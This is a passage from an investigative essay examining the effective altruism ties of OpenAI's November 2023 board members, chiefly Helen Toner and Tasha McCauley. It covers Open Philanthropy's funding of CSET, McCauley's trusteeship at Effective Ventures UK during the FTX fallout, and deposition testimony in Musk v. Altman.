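Even Karnofsky had to put OpenAI's purposes ahead of Open Philanthropy's wishes if the two conflicted, because a director nominated by a donor owes the usual legal duties to the corporation. Open Philanthropy wrote that he would "be an advocate" for certain kinds of work, as any director may. Its leverage was that it could decline to renew the grant if OpenAI ignored him, and it planned to ask whether its involvement had made any concrete difference.

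That leverage was gone before Toner joined the board. By then, the grant's term had ended and Microsoft had invested its first billion dollars. She owed Open Philanthropy no legal duty, and no known agreement gave it a claim on her vote. She may have felt some loyalty to her former employer, but that would need separate evidence.

### From Toner to Anthropic in five questions

Open Philanthropy came up again in Sutskever's deposition for *Musk v. Altman* on 1 October 2025. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, asked him how often the independent directors had come to the office and how well they knew the company. She then asked whether he recalled that Toner had been "associated with Open Philanthropy at some point". Sutskever replied, "I have vague knowledge of that."

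In answer to Eddy's questions, Sutskever said he believed that Karnofsky was, or had been, associated with Open Philanthropy. He agreed that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and confirmed that she and her brother Dario were both with Anthropic. He was unsure whether Karnofsky was also associated with Anthropic, but believed that he had been "at least at some point".

When Eddy asked about Karnofsky's marriage, Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected that this was irrelevant and a waste of time. Eddy answered that she very much disagreed. After asking about Karnofsky and Anthropic, she went straight to the October 2023 paper in which Toner had criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic and had thought it strange for an OpenAI director to publish it. A reader could easily conclude from the order of the questions that Toner favoured a competitor because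 of her connections. Eddy did not ask Sutskever whether he believed this. She also did not ask how the board had chosen Toner, although he was a director at the time and one of the few people who could have answered under oath.

Sutskever had sat on the board with Karnofsky for about four years and with Toner for two. If the directors had thought of her as Open Philanthropy's representative, he should have had more than "vague knowledge" that she once worked there. His answer is limited evidence, since he was recalling events from years before, said he had not dealt with her very often in 2023, and may have been cautious because he was under oath. But it still fits badly with the idea that everyone on the board knew the seat was Open Philanthropy's.

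The facts in Eddy's questions are mostly correct, once she had fixed the slip about the Amodeis. Toner had worked for an organisation whose leader was married to a founder of Anthropic, which is a reason to look for a conflict of interest. Proving one would require evidence that Toner had gained something through these connections, such as a financial interest in Anthropic, or had received confidential information or a request about how to vote. Eddy's questions produced no such evidence. Whether Anthropic stood to gain from the firing is worth asking, especially as the board discussed a merger with it that weekend, but the merger talks are much better evidence of that than the marriage.

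Karnofsky's position was different because his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic, as he has written on the EA Forum. He noted that people sometimes infer his opinions from his marriage, but he did not deny that the conflict might affect his views. Toner's connection to that equity was more distant. Karnofsky used to manage her, but his conflict of interest, though serious, did not necessarily extend to her.

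The chain also looks stronger now than it did in November 2023, when Toner had already left Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky had already left OpenAI's board. Karnofsky joined Anthropic only after the firing, so his job there cannot have influenced anyone's vote. The podcast Clearer Thinking describes him as working on the company's policy for handling the risks of more capable AI.

The same method would connect almost anyone at the top of OpenAI to Anthropic. Altman's connection is more direct than Toner's, since Dario and Daniela Amodei had both worked at his company. He had also served on a board with Karnofsky for four years, but nobody treats these ties as evidence that he was secretly working for a competitor.

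## Helen Toner's career and the funding of CSET

Open Philanthropy had no known right to Toner's seat when the board fired Altman, but Toner might still have been an effective altruist. She had posted on the movement's forum in 2014 and had worked for Open Philanthropy, its largest funder. At the time of the vote she worked at CSET, a research centre set up with Open Philanthropy's money. Press accounts tended to lump these facts together, although they come from different periods of her life and some are much stronger evidence than others.

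### From Melbourne to Washington

Toner grew up in Melbourne and studied chemical engineering at the university there, where she first came across effective altruism. After graduating in 2014, she worked for GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the ones it thinks do the most good per dollar, and for Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell. Karnofsky co-founded both, and they are the only two of her employers that were clearly effective altruist.

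Toner (2019) recalled in *Sustainable motivation* that she helped run Open Philanthropy while its grantmaking expanded, managed a few people and explored AI policy. She told Greenberg (2025), in *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board*, that from 2016 she was "sort of the main person there" thinking about AI policy.

She also recommended at least two grants in 2017: $1.5 million to UCLA's law school for work on AI governance, and $260,000 to a Washington think tank for a manuscript by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, on the dangers of advanced technology. Together they come to less than 1% of the $300 million that The Daily Beast thought she had probably played a large part in directing. She may have recommended others, but it would take a great many grants of similar size to reach $300 million.

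In 2018 Toner spent nine months in Beijing, learning Chinese and studying the country's AI industry as a research affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The centre was an academic group that studied how governments and companies should handle AI, but it was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which had close links to effective altruism. A research affiliation there is a weaker tie to the movement than a job at Open Philanthropy.

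Toner moved to Washington at the start of 2019 to help found CSET, where her first title was director of strategy and plans. She took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown while working there. In September 2021 she joined OpenAI's board, at Karnofsky's invitation according to one Australian newspaper profile. She became CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants in March 2022 and still held that post when she voted to dismiss Altman. Gizmodo mistakenly called her the "director" of CSET that week, when Dewey Murdick ran the centre. Toner became interim executive director in 2025 and still had that title when she testified to a Senate committee in April 2026. CSET now lists her as executive director.

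CSET is part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and advises policymakers on technology and national security. It is not an effective altruist organisation in the ordinary sense, though effective altruists took a strong interest in it. In 2019 the movement's careers charity, 80,000 Hours, interviewed Toner for *Helen Toner on security and emerging technology*, partly about why she and her colleagues had set up CSET and what jobs were available there. But 80,000 Hours also recommends jobs in government, and an institution does not become an effective altruist organisation because effective altruists apply to work there.

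### A member who disliked the name

On 16 October 2014, Toner posted *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* on the EA Forum under the name Helen. In it, she advised people in the movement not to call themselves effective altruists. Nine years later, OpenAI denied that any of its directors was an effective altruist.

Toner wrote that effective altruism asks a question: "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to ..." She contrasted this with most movements, which answer a question, as feminists do when they say that men and women should be equal. She considered giving to health charities in Africa only a best guess at the answer, and thought people in the movement should be glad if someone persuaded them that another cause was better.

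She objected to the name partly on grammatical grounds. Someone who says "I am a feminist" is stating a belief, but "I am an effective altruist" sounds more like a boast that one is unselfish and good at it. She thought the name also led to fruitless questions, such as how much a person had to donate to qualify. She suggested "aspiring effective altruist" or "member of the Effective Altruism movement" instead, and asked readers for better ideas.

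The post leaves little doubt that Toner saw herself as part of the movement in 2014. She referred to it as "we" and ended by saying she could imagine coming to disagree with the people in it, but not giving up its question of how to do the most good. She also thought it was pointless to argue over who "counts", because anyone honestly trying to answer that question was already doing what mattered. By that standard, Toner could stop using the name, leave her friends in the movement and skip its conferences, and still be what most outsiders mean by an effective altruist.

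Other members thought she had left something out. One commented that the movement also has a method, which includes giving everyone's interests roughly equal weight and being willing to compare all the options. In 2019 another member published a reply whose title called effective altruism "an Ideology, not (just) a Question". Their objection has some force, because many people who have never heard of effective altruism wonder how to do the most good, and that doesn't make them part of the movement.

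The post also makes it harder to rely on a person's own statement, which is the best test. Someone who thinks that effective altruists shouldn't call themselves effective altruists is unlikely to do so in public, however committed they are, so Toner's avoidance of the label is weak evidence that it did not fit. She could also have accepted the first sentence of OpenAI's denial as correct by her own use of the term, while a reader who knew about her career would have found it evasive.

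Her other well-known statement is a 2019 talk on sustainable motivation, whose transcript the effective altruism movement's website published in 2020. Toner told her audience to sleep, exercise, take proper weekends and care about things other than work. She said that feeling guilty about one's limits was about as productive as feeling guilty that the world's problems weren't already solved. She liked a version of effective altruism in which people chose how much time and money to dedicate to doing good, and thought that one demanding their whole lives was "doomed". Gizmodo dated the the talk to 2020 and got its message almost backwards, describing it as advice on staying motivated when "you, personally, are responsible for all of the world's problems".

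The talk is still better evidence of a tie than Gizmodo realised. Toner spoke as a member of the community about how "we" should run it, and described how Karnofsky, her former manager, helped her when she was close to burning out. She mentioned that Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, was her boss, so she already worked at CSET by then and had stayed in the movement after leaving Open Philanthropy.

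When Toner summarised her career for Greenberg in February 2025, she called Open Philanthropy "a large philanthropic organization" and explained her later moves by her interest in national security. She neither claimed nor disowned a tie to effective altruism. In November 2025 she was again a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, to talk about AI and geopolitics, so she was at least on good terms with people in the movement. Neither that appearance, two years after the firing, nor the 2019 talk, four years before it, shows how she thought of herself at the time of the vote. She could have drifted away in between, as many people did after FTX collapsed.

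### Who paid for CSET

Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch CSET in January 2019. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) argued that governments would soon face large decisions about AI and would make them badly without good advice. Open Philanthropy shared Danzig's worry that national security officials confuse being ahead in technology with being safe. A country with the best AI can still suffer an accident with it or start an arms race. Open Philanthropy had helped to publicise the report in which Danzig argued this, which was apparently the manuscript for which Toner had recommended a grant.

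The other part of the reasoning was Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation and so had a standing in Washington that few people worried about AI could match. Open Philanthropy also believed that he largely shared its interest in finding "cost-effective ways" to do the most good, which is close to a definition of effective altruism. It warned that if he left, it would "need to reconsider our support".

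Open Philanthropy made two further grants in 2021. CSET announced the second as a $42 million increase, although Open Philanthropy recorded it as $38.92 million. In the announcement, CSET called Open Philanthropy its "main funder" and put total funding at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The next largest funder with published figures was the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Its published grants before the firing went to CyberAI, a project on AI and cybersecurity. In October 2024 it also gave $275,000 to CSET as a whole, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024).

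| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years | Launching CSET |
| From 2020 | Hewlett Foundation | $2 million | CyberAI project |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
| March 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | $3 million over three years | CyberAI project |

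The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation added $250,000 and then $500,000 a year later, according to CSET. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the money from the grants listed here. Its share of CSET's total funding was a little lower because smaller donors also contributed, including a network of universities that promotes technology in the public interest.

CSET's *Funding Policy*, as it stood in September 2026, lists donors in bands by the size of their gifts. Open Philanthropy is alone in the top band, for $10 million or more. If every other donor on the list had given the most its band allows, their gifts would total about $66 million, and Open Philanthropy's three grants would still make up about 60% of all the funding, which is a rough lower limit on its share. The list includes money that arrived after the firing, so the share in November 2023 was probably much closer to 95% than to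 60%.

The same list includes Microsoft and, in the $1 million to $10 million band, the Musk Foundation. Counting an employer's donors as personal ties would now link Toner to Elon Musk, who sued OpenAI.

### What a funder can decide

Open Philanthropy, like any donor to a university centre, had the most power before it signed the agreement. It could choose the subject, the amount and how long the funding would last, and it could decline to pay if it didn't trust the person in charge. It used that power to create CSET, which would begin with AI and security, under a director whose outlook it liked.

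Once the grant begins, the donor has much less control. The money goes to the university, which employs the staff, and the centre has to use it for the purposes in the agreement. Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, told Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, that Open Philanthropy could trust CSET to work towards the mission stated in the agreement (*CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*). How much this limits a centre depends on how the agreement describes the mission. A grant for one report on one question gives the centre little choice over its work. Both of the 2021 grants were for general support, which usually lets the recipient decide what to work on, and Murdick told the newspaper that the money had given his staff "more freedom to explore".

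A donor regains its power when the money runs out, because a centre that wants another grant has a reason to avoid annoying the people who decide on it, even if they never ask for anything. CSET's experience suggests that Open Philanthropy did not judge it very strictly. Matheny was still in charge when Open Philanthropy made its January 2021 grant. By August he had left and Murdick was director, and Open Philanthropy made its second-largest grant to the centre that month. It may have reconsidered its support, as it had said it would, and decided that it liked Murdick's work too.

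CSET expected the 2021 money to last until 2025, so in November 2023 it had about two years before it would need more. This need for funding is the most realistic way Open Philanthropy could have influenced Toner as an OpenAI director. She was responsible for strategy at a centre that depended on Open Philanthropy's goodwill, so she had reason to stay on good terms with it. But that would have affected her vote on Altman only if she believed that Open Philanthropy wanted a particular result and would hold the wrong one against CSET. There is no public evidence of either.

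Toner had closer ties to Open Philanthropy than an ordinary CSET analyst. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, which named her in its account of CSET's founding team. She could plausibly have helped arrange the first grant, but Open Philanthropy's published account does not identify who negotiated it. Luke Muehlhauser was responsible for investigating the grant. Any conflict of interest in 2019 would have been Open Philanthropy's, because it was judging a team that included a former employee.

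### One funder in Washington

Critics of Open Philanthropy's role in Washington can make a good case even if it never changed a word in a CSET report. Open Philanthropy picked the subject and backed a leader who shared its concerns. Such a leader will tend to hire people who already find the same questions important, so they don't need instructions. One of CSET's stated goals was to train people for "key roles within the policy community", and by August 2021 some of its former staff worked for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. A foundation funded by one couple's fortune had therefore helped to decide who would advise the American government on AI, some years before most politicians gave the subject much thought. Voters had no say in this, and few could have known about it.

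In *CSET*, an interview for his newsletter ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider put part of this case to Murdick, CSET's director. Schneider admired CSET and had just named it his think tank of the year, but he pointed out that nearly all its money came from a major funder of effective altruism whose leaders thought about the very long term. He asked how that affected the centre's many former civil servants. He said that having "only one person writing the check" made CSET's situation different from that of larger think tanks such as the Brookings Institution, which don't depend on a single donor.

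Murdick answered that CSET had a "firewall" between its funders and its research. "They don't have any editorial control," he said. "They don't review who we hire." He saw no great conflict between the funder's long-term worries and CSET's daily work, since correcting myths about AI and explaining it to busy officials would help with both. He conceded to the critics that the centre's broad purposes, including the training of future policymakers, were "very much under the directive of our funders", and that the firewall protected only what CSET produced.

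He also told Schneider that CSET took no money from governments or companies, so that it could speak freely. That is no longer true as he put it. Its 2026 donor list includes the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, as well as Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft. CSET now depends less on one foundation, but it takes money from companies that its research may affect.

CSET says its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff's ideas. Employees must disclose outside roles and interests that might overlap with their work, which plainly include a seat on OpenAI's board. The centre may then add a disclosure to a report or take someone off a project. These rules are sensible, but any research centre with one large donor would want to be seen as independent, so CSET's output is better evidence of its independence than its own statements are.

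By the summer of 2021 CSET had published more than 120 reports and translated over 100 Chinese policy documents. Many of the reports covered subjects that have little to do with human extinction, such as military uses of AI, robotics patents and ways of training AI on small amounts of data. CSET's list of Toner's own work includes introductions to AI safety and a paper on AI accidents, which are close to Open Philanthropy's interests, but also a comparison of what the American and Chinese armed forces were buying.

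CSET's work on computer chips is the most interesting case. One analyst, Saif Khan, spent several years studying the machines that make advanced chips and found that only democratic countries could supply them. Schneider credits CSET with changing the debate on export controls, which the United States has used to keep China behind. This is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's warning in 2019 that a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make AI more dangerous. But Murdick thought that controlling the machines might slow down dangerous technology, and many people who fear AI would welcome that. Schneider had also heard that effective altruists worried about a world run by China. CSET's reports can't do much to settle the charge of influence if a report can support it by favouring either competition or restraint.

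Schneider also saw an advantage in CSET's dependence on a single donor, Open Philanthropy. A think tank with many funders has to keep raising money for its next project, and funders are unlikely to pay for anything strange. He estimated that some CSET reports had cost more than $750,000, whereas policy organisations usually spend $100,000 to $200,000. With that much money, CSET could let Khan read about chipmaking for years, or sort some 240 million research articles into a map of the world's science. Few other donors would have paid for either.

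Most of CSET's founding staff appeared to come from outside the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy named seven team members besides Matheny, including a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a retired military appeals judge, a former Pentagon official and a Georgetown expert on cybersecurity. Toner was the only one of the seven whose biography mentioned an effective altruist employer.

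CSET's funding greatly influenced which subjects it studied, since CSET would not have existed without it. There is much less reason to think the funding determined the findings. It is also very weak evidence of the private beliefs of CSET's staff, who included career intelligence officers with no other link to effective altruism.

### Toner's ties when she voted

Toner's strongest institutional tie to effective altruism is her past employment. She had worked for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, both central to the movement, and at Open Philanthropy she recommended grants and helped to start its programme on AI policy. But she had left by 2018, more than five years before the vote. CSET was not an effective altruist organisation, so her senior post there in 2023 does not count as a governing post at one.

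Toner's employer, CSET, got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. She had helped to found CSET, and a renewal of its funding was not far off. This current tie therefore deserves more weight than an employer's funding usually would, but it is evidence of a professional relationship and only weak evidence of her convictions.

She also shared the movement's concern about AI and knew some of its leading figures well. Neither fact adds much to the rest, because her interest in AI policy began at Open Philanthropy and she knew Karnofsky as her manager there. Counting them separately from her job would count the same tie more than once.

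Her own statements are more informative. She spoke as a member of the movement in 2014 and again in 2019, the second time after she had moved to CSET. "Effective altruist" was a fair description of her then, even though she had advised against using the phrase. It is a reasonable guess for November 2023. Nothing in her career points to a break with the movement, but there is no comparable statement from the time of the vote, and by then she had spent nearly five years working in national security, where most of her colleagues had come from outside the movement.

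OpenAI portrayed its independent directors as outsiders to effective altruism. That description may have fit Toner better in 2023 than in 2019, but OpenAI did not mention that she had once lectured effective altruists on how to run their community.

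## Tasha McCauley and Effective Ventures UK

When Tasha McCauley voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, she was one of three trustees of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. None of the other three directors who voted with her had such a strong formal tie to the movement. Toner had left her last job at an effective altruist organisation more than five years earlier. McCauley has said so little in public that it is hard to tell what she thinks of effective altruism.

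### Robots, maps and an unexplained appointment

McCauley is a technology entrepreneur. She co-founded Fellow Robots and was formerly chief executive of GeoSim Systems, according to GovAI, the research centre where Toner was once an affiliate. Fellow Robots built machines that helped customers find things in shops, and GeoSim made 3D digital models of cities. Neither company was an effective altruist organisation.

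McCauley joined OpenAI's board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a Californian news site that covered her testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. How she got the seat is undocumented. Loeber found her in OpenAI's tax filing for 2018 but found nothing on when or how she had joined. OpenAI (2019) named her as one of five non-employee directors when it announced its for-profit subsidiary, but didn't explain why it had chosen her. The blogger Scott Alexander, who knows the effective altruism movement well, wrote in November 2023 that he was "not sure how Tasha McCauley got her seat" (quoted on the index page *Tasha McCauley*).

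Karnofsky may have suggested McCauley, since he was on the board in 2018 and Open Philanthropy was still paying out its grant. Any of the other directors, who included Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo and Reid Hoffman, could also have suggested her. Or she may have got the seat because of her work. OpenAI was doing robotics research, and two months before McCauley joined, the board had added Sue Yoon, who soon went on to lead robotics projects at Google. Nobody has produced evidence for any of these explanations. OpenAI did not pay McCauley for being a director in 2021, according to tax data published by ProPublica.

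McCauley's post at Effective Ventures UK cannot have been the reason OpenAI appointed her, because she took it up more than two and a half years after joining OpenAI's board. Her seat on that board could have helped her get the post, since by 2021 an OpenAI director would have been an attractive recruit for a charity whose projects took a strong interest in AI. The charity does not seem to have explained its choice either.

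### One of three trustees

McCauley was a trustee from 1 July 2021 to 14 March 2024, according to the British company register. Its entry, Companies House's *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION (UK)*, lists the charity's trustees as its directors. By 17 November 2023, she had been a trustee for more than two years. Six other people served with her before that date.

| Trustee | Other work | Dates as trustee |
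|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | Philosopher, co-founder of Giving What We Can | February 2012 to September 2023 |
| Toby Ord | Philosopher, co-founder of Giving What We Can | February 2012 to July 2022 |
| Nick Beckstead | Open Philanthropy, then the FTX Foundation | February 2012 to April 2019; July 2021 to August 2023 |
| Claire Zabel | Open Philanthropy | July 2019 to March 2024 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | March 2020 to February 2023 |
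| Lincoln Quirk | Co-founder of Sendwave, a money-transfer company | Since May 2023 |

When McCauley joined the board, it consisted almost entirely of the movement's founders and staff of its main institutions. Most of them later left, and after MacAskill resigned on 21 September 2023, eight weeks before Altman's firing, only McCauley, Zabel and Quirk remained.

From that day, Companies House also registered each of the three as a "person with significant control". British law uses this term mainly for people who have more than a quarter of the votes in a company. With one vote per trustee, each trustee has exactly a quarter of the votes when there are four and a third when there are three, which is probably why the register changed when MacAskill left. The term does not mean that McCauley owned any of the charity, which has no shareholders.

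The Daily Beast placed McCauley on the "UK board" of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is more accurate than it looks. Companies House records show that the charity's legal name was Centre for Effective Altruism until 25 August 2022. It then became Effective Ventures, and the Centre continued under the old name as one of its projects. McCauley was therefore legally a director of the Centre for Effective Altruism for her first year, and she almost certainly knew she was working for the effective altruism movement.

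OpenAI's denial portrayed the independent directors as outsiders to the movement. These dates show that this was wrong for McCauley, however she described herself, because she was one of three people in charge of the movement's central British charity when OpenAI issued the denial.

### What a trustee answers for

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, states in *Trustees EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* that trustees are responsible for "controlling the work, management and administration of the charity". In a charity of this size, they leave most of the daily work to staff but remain responsible for it. They must act within their powers and only in the charity's interests, inform themselves properly before making decisions, manage conflicts of interest, and reach decisions that a reasonable board could have reached. A trustee who breaches these duties may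 have to cover the charity's losses with their own money.

The trustees of Effective Ventures UK oversaw a good deal of the effective altruism movement. Projects such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours were part of the charity and had no separate legal existence, so their money belonged to the charity and the trustees were ultimately responsible for their problems.

The charity's stated purposes closely matched the movement's early programme. They included making charities more efficient, teaching people about the ethics of choosing a career, and researching the best ways to reduce poverty. AI was not among them. But the trustees could also choose other charitable purposes, and by 2021 the movement was spending heavily on preventing disasters.

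McCauley's post as a trustee of Effective Ventures UK is better evidence of a tie to effective altruism than a job or a grant would be. A trustee had to help decide who ran the charity and whether it was using its money well, which is difficult without some view of what effective altruism is for. An employee or grant recipient can do their work without such a view.

It seems likely that McCauley at least sympathised with effective altruism, since trustees of English charities are normally unpaid and this one would soon demand a great deal of her time. The charity may have valued her experience of running companies, but she was not a lawyer or an accountant whom it might have wanted only for professional advice.

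McCauley's duty to act only in the charity's interests applied to her decisions as a trustee, not to her votes at OpenAI. Effective Ventures UK also had no obvious way to gain from Altman's dismissal.

### Sixteen months of FTX

McCauley had been a trustee for sixteen months when FTX went bankrupt, and she helped deal with the consequences for another sixteen months. The charity reported the bankruptcy to its regulator on 19 November 2022. At the time, it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies, and two of its five trustees had worked with FTX's charitable arm, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). One was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund.

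The two people the Commission did not name were Beckstead and MacAskill. The board excluded both from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy, which left McCauley, Zabel and Cotton-Barratt to handle it. Cotton-Barratt resigned in February 2023. From then until Quirk joined in May, only McCauley and Zabel could decide how the movement's central British charity dealt with the collapse of the movement's best-known donor.

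The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December 2022. Such an inquiry gives the regulator legal powers to demand documents and does not imply wrongdoing. Civil Society's *Commission probes charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2023) reported that the Commission had no indication that the trustees had done wrong. The Commission wanted to know whether the charity's assets were at risk, and how the board handled relations with funders and conflicts of interest.

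The trustees set the FTX money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who suspect that property they are about to handle came from a crime. After taking legal advice, they agreed to give the money back, and the charity returned about $4.2 million. In 2023 they also reported a safeguarding incident involving a former trustee, from before that person joined the board. They investigated it, found no wider pattern in the charity and rewrote their safeguarding policies. The Commission advised them to strengthen the policies further.

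The inquiry ended on 22 May 2024, ten weeks after McCauley left. The Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity, and it particularly credited those without connections to FTX, including McCauley. Its head of investigations, Amy Spiller, said in a press release that the regulator was satisfied with how the trustees had protected the charity's assets and resolved conflicts of interest. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report, saying it had found "no wrongdoing".

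Alongside its praise, the report found that staff had stopped following the charity's financial procedures as its income grew, and that it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Nobody had trained the trustees to recognise conflicts of interest, and until October 2022 new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts when they joined. McCauley shares responsibility for these weaknesses from July 2021 onwards, although some of them predated her time on the board.

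The rule on disclosure meant that Effective Ventures UK had not required McCauley to declare her OpenAI board seat. The seat was public, so her colleagues presumably knew about it, and the Commission's report does not mention OpenAI. But a charity that gave career advice to people interested in AI had a director of a leading AI company on its board for over a year without any formal procedure for dealing with her dual role.

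McCauley had wanted to leave Effective Ventures UK for months before she voted to dismiss Altman. The charity's chief executive announced her departure and Zabel's in February 2024, in *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, and wrote that both had originally hoped to step down about a year earlier. They had stayed to see the charity through "a trying time", decide on its future and find new trustees. The failure at OpenAI is therefore unlikely to be why McCauley left.

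The announcement is weak evidence of McCauley's views on effective altruism. The chief executive did not say why she wanted to leave, and trustees step down for many ordinary reasons, so her wish to go does not show that she had lost faith in the movement after FTX. Nor does her decision to stay show devotion to it. If she and Zabel had left in early 2023, in the middle of the inquiry, nobody on the charity's board could have decided anything about FTX, and a conscientious person might have stayed for that reason alone. Still, she kept a post that publicly tied her to effective altruism in a year when many people were distancing themselves from it.

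### The Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND

McCauley also advised the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), as did Toner. GovAI says it left Oxford University to become an independent nonprofit in 2021. Loeber counted six people on its advisory board in November 2023. The other four included GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, and someone who worked for Open Philanthropy, which Loeber described as GovAI's main funder.

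Loeber thought this was a serious problem. He called GovAI "highly ideological" and argued that two of OpenAI's six directors should not have been so closely associated with it, because their votes would be predictable. He would have asked McCauley to give up her seat to "a true independent Director". A reader objected that it was not so easy to tell which organisations were ideological. GovAI's staff study questions on which people who worry about AI often disagree, such as AI regulation, relations between the United States and China, and how AI companies should govern themselves.

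Serving together on GovAI's advisory board shows that McCauley and Toner knew each other outside OpenAI and cared about the same subject, but not that they voted as a pair. Advisers have none of a trustee's legal responsibility, and an outside expert can advise a research centre without sharing its funders' beliefs. GovAI now lists both women on its board of directors, a more senior role, but its annual report covering 2023 and the first months of 2024 still had a section on an advisory board. The promotion therefore seems to have come after the firing and should not count as a tie at the time of the vote.

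LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, lists the Centre for Effective Altruism as another of GovAI's donors. If so, a project for which McCauley was legally responsible as a trustee had at some point supported a centre that she advised. Such overlaps make people suspicious of the effective altruism movement, whose funders, charities and research groups often share the same few dozen people. Her role at GovAI also adds less to the evidence of her ties to the movement than it seems to, since it may have come through the same circle as her trusteeship.

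Her link to RAND, a large American policy research institute, is weaker. LittleSis lists her as an "adjunct senior management scientist" there, and adjuncts usually work part-time or occasionally. Open Philanthropy was funding some of RAND's AI work by 2023, and Jason Matheny, Toner's former boss at CSET, became RAND's president in 2022. But RAND gets most of its money from the American government and has studied defence since the 1940s.

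McCauley's concern about AI predates all of these positions except perhaps the one at GovAI. She signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 recommendations from a 2017 conference in California. The recommendations included research into making AI safe and planning against catastrophic risks. Altman, Sutskever and Musk also signed, so her signature does not distinguish her from Altman, whom she later voted to dismiss.

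### A senior post and few opinions

Critics who wanted to show that McCauley was an effective altruist had to rely on the positions she had held, whereas they could quote Toner's own words. Nobody seems to have found an essay or talk in which McCauley discusses the movement as one of its members. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*, from 2024, said that Toner had said little about the firing when she left and that McCauley had said "even less", and then mentioned McCauley's ties to effective altruism.

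McCauley gave a deposition in the lawsuit in 2025, and the court unsealed part of it in early 2026, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). The jury watched video segments of the deposition on 7 May 2026. The Mendocino Voice described her as nervous and sometimes halting. She said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's nonprofit structure when she joined because it was "structured to resist pressure from investors", and she stressed that the board could do its job only if management kept it informed.

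The site's account of her testimony does not mention effective altruism. It describes her interest in who controls a powerful company and whether they can be trusted. Many effective altruists share that interest, but it is also roughly what OpenAI promised in its founding documents, and a professor of nonprofit law with no interest in the movement could have given the same answers. In May 2024, McCauley and Toner had argued similarly in The Economist that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves and that governments should regulate them.

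McCauley does not seem to have said publicly whether she considers herself an effective altruist. Her silence is weak evidence either way, because she rarely speaks in public and "effective altruist" had become an insult by the time reporters became interested in her. OpenAI's denial is also weak evidence, because there is no sign that the company had asked her.

The best evidence that McCauley was an effective altruist is still that she helped govern one of the movement's most important charities for more than two years, including during its worst crisis. In November 2023, a newspaper could safely have called her a leader of an effective altruist organisation. Calling her an effective altruist would have been a reasonable inference, and probably correct, but the newspaper would have had no quotation to support it.

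## The directors without effective altruist posts: Sutskever, D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman

Dismissing Altman took four votes, and Toner and McCauley had two of them. The others came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. Nobody has shown that either man worked for an effective altruist organisation or sat on the board of one. People who called the two men effective altruists relied on their opinions about AI and the people they knew. Similar evidence exists for Altman and Greg Brockman, the two directors who lost their seats, but hardly anyone calls them effective altruists.

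### The extinction statement of May 2023

At least three of the six directors signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023 with hundreds of signatures. Its single 22-word sentence calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Altman's name comes fourth on the list and Sutskever's tenth. D'Angelo signed as chief executive of Quora and a board member of OpenAI, and his name is two places above that of Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. The roughly 190 people whom the Center lists first do not include Brockman, or Toner and McCauley, the two directors with documented ties to effective altruism. Those names are therefore not a reliable way to identify the effective altruists on OpenAI's board.

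Some of the signatories were close to effective altruism. Besides Moskovitz, they include the philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on poverty inspired many of the movement's founders. But Bill Gates signed too, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the musician Grimes, a sitting congressman and Microsoft's chief technology officer. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* highlights the writers of the standard AI textbooks and executives from most of the large AI companies, though no leader of Meta had signed. The Center wanted to show how many different experts took the danger seriously, so it had good reason to collect names from outside the movement.

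Open Philanthropy helped fund the Center, so the Center's statement was not wholly independent of effective altruism. But that funding is poor evidence that the people who signed the statement, such as Microsoft's chief technology officer, had joined the movement.

The statement also committed nobody to anything, so a chief executive could agree that AI might kill everyone and still keep training models. Two months earlier, another open letter, which Elon Musk signed, had called for a six-month halt to the development of more powerful AI systems. Altman criticised that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune (2023) reported that he and several other industry leaders who had not signed it were willing to sign the new one. A signature is good evidence that someone took the risk seriously in May 2023, but it doesn't show what they wanted to do about it.

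### Sutskever and superintelligence

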